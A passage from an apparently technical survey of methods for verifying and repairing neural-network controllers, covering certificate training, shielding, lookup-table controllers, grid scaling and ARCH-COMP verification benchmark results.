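Trainify's controllers passed only on the three tasks where conventional training also passed. For mountain car and CartPole, the properties were rules about which action to take in certain states, and Jin and colleagues had not tested these properties. Yang and colleagues' explanation for the failures, which fits how Trainify's loop works, is that Trainify subdivides the state space but has no way to discourage an unwanted action.

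The Tora failures are more puzzling, because the property closely resembles one that Jin and colleagues report proving for both network sizes. The two groups may have used different starting states, step limits or verifiers. Trainify should also stop only once its own check passes, so a final controller that fails must have come from a run that ended for some other reason, or have passed a check that differed from the one applied afterwards. Trainify's pendulum controller also earned a reward of −329 here but −131 in Jin and colleagues' tests, though with a different network. The results evidently depend a lot on the set-up, so this comparison can't settle which method is better.

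### Training a certificate along with the controller

Reachability analysis has to follow a system for hundreds of steps. A certificate can replace this with conditions on a single step. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a second network, $V$, that assigns a number to every state. For some constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy three conditions:

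- $V \le \beta$ at every starting state.
- $V \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with $V \le \beta$, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$.

The value of $V$ then starts at or below $\beta$ and keeps decreasing along the run, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. If $V$ has a lower bound, it can't keep decreasing forever, so the run must reach the goal.

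For example, suppose a system's state $x$ starts between −1 and 1 and halves at every step. States with $|x| \ge 2$ are unsafe, and the goal is $|x| \le 0.1$. The function $V = |x|$ works with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because each step outside the goal lowers $V$ by half of $|x|$, which is more than 0.05.

Mandal and colleagues train the controller and $V$ together until they meet all the conditions on the training data. A verifier called Marabou then searches for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, they add points near that state to the training data and train both networks again. This loop may never end, so they set a limit of 12 hours.

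The researchers tested the method on spacecraft docking with the same equations as in Docking2D, but with the spacecraft starting much closer to the target. Ordinary certificates succeeded in only one of 25 attempts. Fixing the value of $V$ by hand in the goal and unsafe regions made training easier and produced proofs for starting positions up to 3 m away in each direction. To go further, the researchers trained a sequence of controllers, each with its own certificate. Each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers. Five stages extended the proof to 11 m and took a little over 5.7 hours in total.

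ReachECO started from 70 to 120 m away in each direction and took at most about an hour. The comparison favours it partly because its controllers have one action per box, while Mandal and colleagues verified ordinary ReLU networks. Their proof covers the states at each decision but not the motion in between.

The certificate guarantees that the spacecraft will arrive, but possibly very late. In the experiments $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-7}$, so the conditions allow up to ten million steps for $V to fall by one unit. In simulations before this training, most of the controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

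### Training on reachable sets

Some methods include reachable sets in the training loss to make the controller more likely to pass the check. Suppose a car's true path always stays 1 m from an obstacle, but the verifier's error adds 1.5 m to the computed set. An ordinary reward would not penalise this, but a loss based on the computed set penalises its 0.5 m overlap with the obstacle. Training then favours a controller that keeps further away or is easier to bound tightly. Kresse and colleagues place several papers in this group, including *Verification in the Loop* by Wang and colleagues (2021), *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* by Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* by Shen and Chou (2026). A low loss does not prove safety, so the final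 controller still has to pass a sound check.

### Watching the controller only where it might fail

A designer can add a *shield* instead of repairing the controller. A shield is a separate program that tests each proposed action and replaces it if it would break the rules. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even controllers that seem safe can need one. They trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 simulated trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each of them hit a wall.

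With a shield running all the time, the agents had no collisions, compared with collision rates of 0.2 to 0.6 per cent without it. The shield replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but it had to check every action, and the overhead was 31 to 40 times.

Corsi and colleagues reduce this slowdown by verifying the network in advance. They divide the input space into regions and use sampling to estimate which of them are safe. Marabou then checks each of those regions, and the shield runs only outside the ones confirmed safe. If the shield ran for a fifth of the steps and made each of those take 35 times as long, the whole run would take about eight times as long as without a shield, instead of 35 times.

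The program must also check quickly whether the current state needs the shield. The navigation task had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so searching them all would cancel out much of the time saved. Corsi and colleagues therefore group the regions into fewer clusters.

Kresse and colleagues compare their repaired controllers to a shield that makes all its decisions in advance. ReachECO's patches need no safety calculations while the system runs. An ordinary shield does, but it can protect an existing network without changing it. Its rule must look far enough ahead to keep the system out of the losing set, where no replacement action can help.

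### What each method changes and guarantees

All the methods in the table need a formal requirement. The guarantees apply to the system as modelled.

| Method | What it changes | What the designer must know beforehand | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainify | The boxes, then the whole controller | The dynamics and starting states | The requirements hold if the loop ends, but it may not end |
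| ReachECO | The actions in selected boxes | The dynamics, starting states and replacement actions; the losing set helps but is optional | It ends with a safety proof or "unknown", and finds a repair if one can pass and the search covers its actions |
| Reintrainer | The reward, then the whole controller | The dynamics, for rules that span several steps | The properties hold if the loop ends, but it may not end |
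| Joint training with a certificate | The controller and the certificate | The dynamics, starting states and goal; for a sequence of certificates, also the intermediate regions | If the loop ends, the system reaches its goal and is safe at every decision |
| Losses based on reachable sets | The training loss | The dynamics and starting states | Nothing until the controller passes a separate check |
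| Verification-guided shielding | Individual actions while the system runs | A rule from which a program can construct a shield | The shielded system never breaks the rule |

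## Does the method work beyond small control tasks?

The verified systems in this line of work have at most twelve state variables, and most have between two and four. For larger systems, learning and verification are separate problems, and learning has so far scaled much further. A controller may learn to act well on coarse inputs even though nobody can verify its closed loop, and a finished proof may rest on assumptions that a real machine violates.

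### Learning to walk on coarse inputs

ReachECO repairs a type of controller that Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, designed for small, low-power chips. It replaces the multiplications of an ordinary network with lookup tables. Proofs were not the main aim, but these controllers have the property that box-based verification needs, because every state in a box gets the same action. They compute an action in four steps:

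1. Normalise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then clip the result to between −10 and 10.
2. Compare the result with 63 thresholds, which lie closer together near zero. Each threshold produces a 1 if the value is at or above it and a 0 otherwise. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, for example, a value of 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0.
3. Pass these bits through two layers of about 1,024 tables each. A table reads six bits and returns one. Six bits have 64 combinations, so a table with 64 entries can represent any yes-or-no rule about them.
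4. For each motor, count the ones in its share of the last layer and convert the count into a force. A robot with six motors has 171 tables per motor, so each motor can receive 172 different forces.

A table's output jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore estimates one from the differences between the table's entries. Gradient descent adjusts both the entries and which six bits each table reads. The finished controller is an exact Boolean circuit.

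Kresse and Lampert tested the design on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, they trained ten controllers of each kind and ran each controller 1,000 times. The table gives the median total reward. The middle column shows networks whose weights and internal values have only 2 or 3 bits.

| Robot | Ordinary network | 2- or 3-bit network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
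| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

Humanoid is the hardest of these for a grid because its controller takes 376 numbers as input. The lookup tables' performance was still within 2 per cent of the ordinary network's, a difference well below the variation between training runs.

HalfCheetah is the exception, where the robot learned to run but ran more slowly. Kresse and Lampert trained a much larger controller with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input, and its median rose to about 10,300. Since they changed both numbers at once, the result doesn't show whether the original controller had too few tables or boxes that were too large.

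### How coarse can the inputs be?

*Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) offers some evidence on whether the method works beyond small control tasks. It trains 2- and 3-bit networks with rounding built in, and varies the precision of the inputs separately from that of the weights. Rounding the inputs divides the state space into boxes with one action each, as training on abstract states does.

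Input precision was the main limit on performance. If rounding makes two similar sensor readings identical, later layers can't distinguish them. Rounding inside the network does less harm because many neurons carry overlapping information. Reward on HalfCheetah began to fall at 5 bits, or 32 levels, per input. The lookup-table controller distinguishes 64 levels, so its lower score on HalfCheetah is probably due mostly to having too few tables, although the two designs space their levels differently.

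The other robots needed less precision. The selected networks used 3 bits (eight levels) per input for Ant and Walker2d, 4 bits for Humanoid, 6 for Hopper and 8 for HalfCheetah.

The standard for matching the ordinary networks was fairly lenient. A rounded network passed if its mean reward was within one standard deviation of theirs, and rewards on Hopper vary a lot between training runs. The network selected for Hopper passed, but its median reward in the table is about a third lower than the ordinary network's.

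Both types of controller performed about as well as ordinary networks or better on noisy inputs, except for some small lookup-table controllers on Humanoid. Kresse and Lampert suggest that training on coarse inputs forces a controller to behave similarly in neighbouring boxes, since a tiny change can move the state from one box to the next. That might also explain why Trainify's controllers lost reward more slowly than conventional ones under noise, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

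These results don't verify that a Humanoid controller is safe. Both papers measure reward in simulated runs, and a controller with a high median reward could still fall occasionally. ReachECO has certified lookup-table controllers, but only for systems with up to four dimensions.

### Counting the boxes

With 100 intervals per dimension, the number of boxes grows as follows:

| State dimensions | Boxes |
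|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ |

A program that processed a billion boxes per second would need about 32 million years for the last row.

Coarser inputs greatly reduce the number of boxes. With eight intervals per dimension, as in the 3-bit networks, a twelve-dimensional system has about 69 billion boxes, less than three times as many as the two-dimensional mountain car had in the 2021 experiments. But the CartPole experiments showed that a grid fine enough for good control can be too coarse for a proof.

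For Humanoid, even the coarsest useful grid is far too large. On average, 275 of its 376 inputs were connected to at least one table. A single threshold on each of those inputs would already produce $2^{275}$ boxes, or about $10^{83}$. Many of these combinations can never occur, because the inputs depend on one another, but a verifier would need to rule them out.

Finding the box that contains a given state is easy by comparison. On a uniform grid, a lookup in twelve dimensions takes only about six times as long as in two. This keeps the controller fast but doesn't limit how many boxes the verifier has to process.

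### When do only a few boxes matter?

A verifier can skip every box that the system never enters, so the total number of boxes matters less than how many the reachable set touches at each step. A set that spans $k$ intervals in each of $n$ dimensions can touch $k^n$ boxes. In twelve dimensions, that is 531,441 boxes for $k = 3$ and 4,096 for $k = 2$, and even a tiny set spans two intervals per dimension if it straddles a border in every dimension.

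This works well if the starting set is small and the controller steers neighbouring states towards each other. It also helps if the controller ignores some variables, because the verifier doesn't need to split the set along a dimension that has no thresholds.

Strong relationships between the variables could also reduce the number of boxes. If all twelve variables rise together, for example, the reachable states form a thin line through the state space. With 100 intervals per dimension, the line crosses at most 99 borders in each dimension, so it touches at most 1,189 boxes. However, BBReach encloses the successors of each piece in a rectangle, which discards the relationship and adds boxes around the line.

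A wide starting set removes much of the advantage. The quadrotor benchmark at ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, lets six of the drone's twelve variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 and sets the rest to zero. If the intervals were 0.1 wide, the starting set alone would cover 262,144 boxes. LinCon's twelve-dimensional proof avoided this problem by using a much smaller starting set and a single box.

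Merging reduces the number of pieces but takes time. The original BBReach merges rectangles that overlap or lie within a preset distance of each other. It finds them by comparing every pair, so ten times as many pieces need about 100 times as many comparisons. With 262,144 pieces, each step needs about 34 billion comparisons. Tian and colleagues tested BBReach on seven tasks with two to six dimensions, which involved far fewer pieces.

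### What can tools for ordinary networks verify?

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a good indication of what is possible without boxes. It describes how five tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Four tools verified it |
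| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Two tools verified it |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | All five verified it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool verified it |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | One tool verified it from a smaller starting set |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All five verified it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Two tools verified it |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Four tools found a violation |

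One of the five tools, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously instead of in steps, so its results are for slightly different systems. The other four tools verified the single pendulum, but immrax found a violation because of this difference.

The quadrotor result weakens the case for using boxes in larger systems. The tool CORA verified an ordinary network with three hidden layers in 30 seconds from the wide starting set described above. CROWN-Reach, another entrant, split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six starting ranges were 100 times narrower. LinCon's lead over Polar and Verisig 2.0 on its own quadrotor task is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with newer tools.

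Verification gets harder with more time steps as well as more dimensions. CartPole has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps, and each step adds error. CORA verified it only for a starting range cut to 40 per cent in every dimension, which is less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

The box-based approach has had its best results on long runs. ReachECO followed its docking controllers for more than 850 steps, longer than any run in the competition. Tools for ordinary networks have handled more dimensions. But the controllers and specifications differ, so neither approach has clearly outperformed the other.

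The navigation benchmark tests a different way of making a controller easier to verify. Its second controller was trained on sets of possible inputs instead of single points, but it can still give every state a different action. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify the second. Training with verification in mind can therefore make verification much faster even without boxes, though the benchmark compares only one controller of each kind.

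Progress since then has been modest. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report essentially unchanged results for four returning tools on the same 12 benchmarks, although JuliaReach became about three times faster on several. Docking remained unsolved. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Humanoid has more than 30 times as many inputs, so verifying it is also far beyond what these tools have been shown to do.

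### Why image classifiers are an easier case

Researchers at East China Normal University have also used intervals outside control tasks. In *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on intervals of pixel values to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to the pixels can change the label.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the intervals are 0.1 wide, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.02. A pixel at 0.43 will always stay in the interval from 0.4 to 0.5. If every pixel stays in its interval, the network receives the same input for every altered version of the image, so one query is enough to check them all. But a pixel at 0.49 can move into the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. Each pixel that can fall in two intervals doubles the number of possible inputs, so ten such pixels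 give 1,024.

The usual measure is *verified error*, the share of test images for which there is no proof that the classifier gives the right label under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is the remaining share. Zhang, Xue and colleagues report that their method reduced verified error by up to 95.64 per cent compared with earlier methods, and that it worked on networks with up to 138 million parameters. This is a relative reduction, so in the best case a verified error of 20 per cent would fall to just under 1 per cent, and certified accuracy would rise to about 99 per cent.

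The method scales to images, which have far more dimensions than any of the control tasks, mainly because robustness concerns a single decision. The verifier starts from a known image and a small range around it, determines the label and stops. In a closed loop, it also has to bound the dynamics and then repeat the process from a larger and less regular set. In addition, a range of allowed pixel changes is already a box, so enclosing it in a box adds no error.

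The standard for success is also lower for image classifiers. A classifier with proofs for 95 per cent of its test images has a certified accuracy of 95 per cent, and the other images don't affect those proofs. A safety proof for a controller has to cover every state the controller can reach, so one failing box can leave the whole system unverified.

### When the equations are missing or incomplete

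If nobody knows a system's exact equations, engineers can fit a model to measurements and widen each successor set by a bound on the model's error. The bound must hold in every state the system can reach, but measurements cover only some states, so the engineers also need an assumption about how much the error can change between measured states.

Walking robots are hard to verify even with a perfect model, because the forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. A verifier may have to consider contact and no contact separately for each point that can touch the ground. With eight such points, there are up to 256 combinations per time step.

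Bounded disturbances fit the method well. Three tools verified one of the competition's benchmarks, a simple car model with an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. Normally distributed noise is harder, since no finite box contains every possible value. Verification would have to bound the probability of failure instead, as it would for policies that choose actions at random.

People can also make a system unpredictable. In an aircraft benchmark at the competition, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can often choose between three accelerations. Over ten steps, there are up to 59,049 possible sequences of choices. The requirement covers all of them, but the organisers let tools that couldn't handle this assume a fixed rule for the pilot's choices. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, three tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always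 chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report the two cases separately because a proof for the middle choice alone would not satisfy the requirement.

### Real hardware and cameras

The proofs usually assume that the controller reads the state and acts on it at the same instant. Real machines have a delay, which Kresse and Lampert note must commonly stay below 100 milliseconds in automated driving. Two cars closing at 20 m/s get 2 m closer in 100 milliseconds, enough to turn a safe gap into a collision.

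Small circuits almost eliminate the delay from computing the action. The rounded networks took between 0.2 and 243 microseconds on a cheap programmable chip, and the standard lookup-table controllers took 20 to 30 nanoseconds. These figures come from the chip maker's design tools and leave out sensor and motor delays, which a proof would still have to include.

The experiments with Trainify, BBReach, LinCon and ReachECO used simulated systems, as did both studies by Kresse and Lampert. Kresse and Lampert cite an earlier experiment on a real pendulum, in which a controller largely kept its performance with 4-bit weights but lost much of it with 3-bit weights. That experiment rounded the weights of a finished network, so it doesn't test training on boxes.

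A greyscale camera image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, so a grid over such images would be far larger than one for Humanoid. A closed-loop proof would also need equations describing which images can follow the current one, and the next image depends on the lighting, the weather and everything else in view. Kresse and Lampert leave controllers that use cameras to future work.

To get around this, a separate network could estimate the position from the image and pass that estimate to a controller trained on boxes. If the estimate's error had a known limit, the verifier could follow the controller's action for every box the estimate might fall in. The proof would then depend on someone establishing that limit for every image the camera could produce.

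### Goals without a formula

A designer who wants a car to "drive considerately" has to replace that goal with rules a program can check, such as limits on distance and braking. The proof covers only those rules, so a controller could satisfy all of them and still drive badly.

A safety rule can be hard to verify even when it is a precise formula. The docking benchmark's speed limit depends on the distance from the target, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares. The dynamics and the controller are fairly simple, so Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear rule for the benchmark remaining unsolved.

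Language-model agents seem to violate all of these assumptions, although this is an inference and not a result from the experiments. Their input is text of varying length, no known equations predict how a website or a person will respond, and most of their tasks have no formal definition of success.
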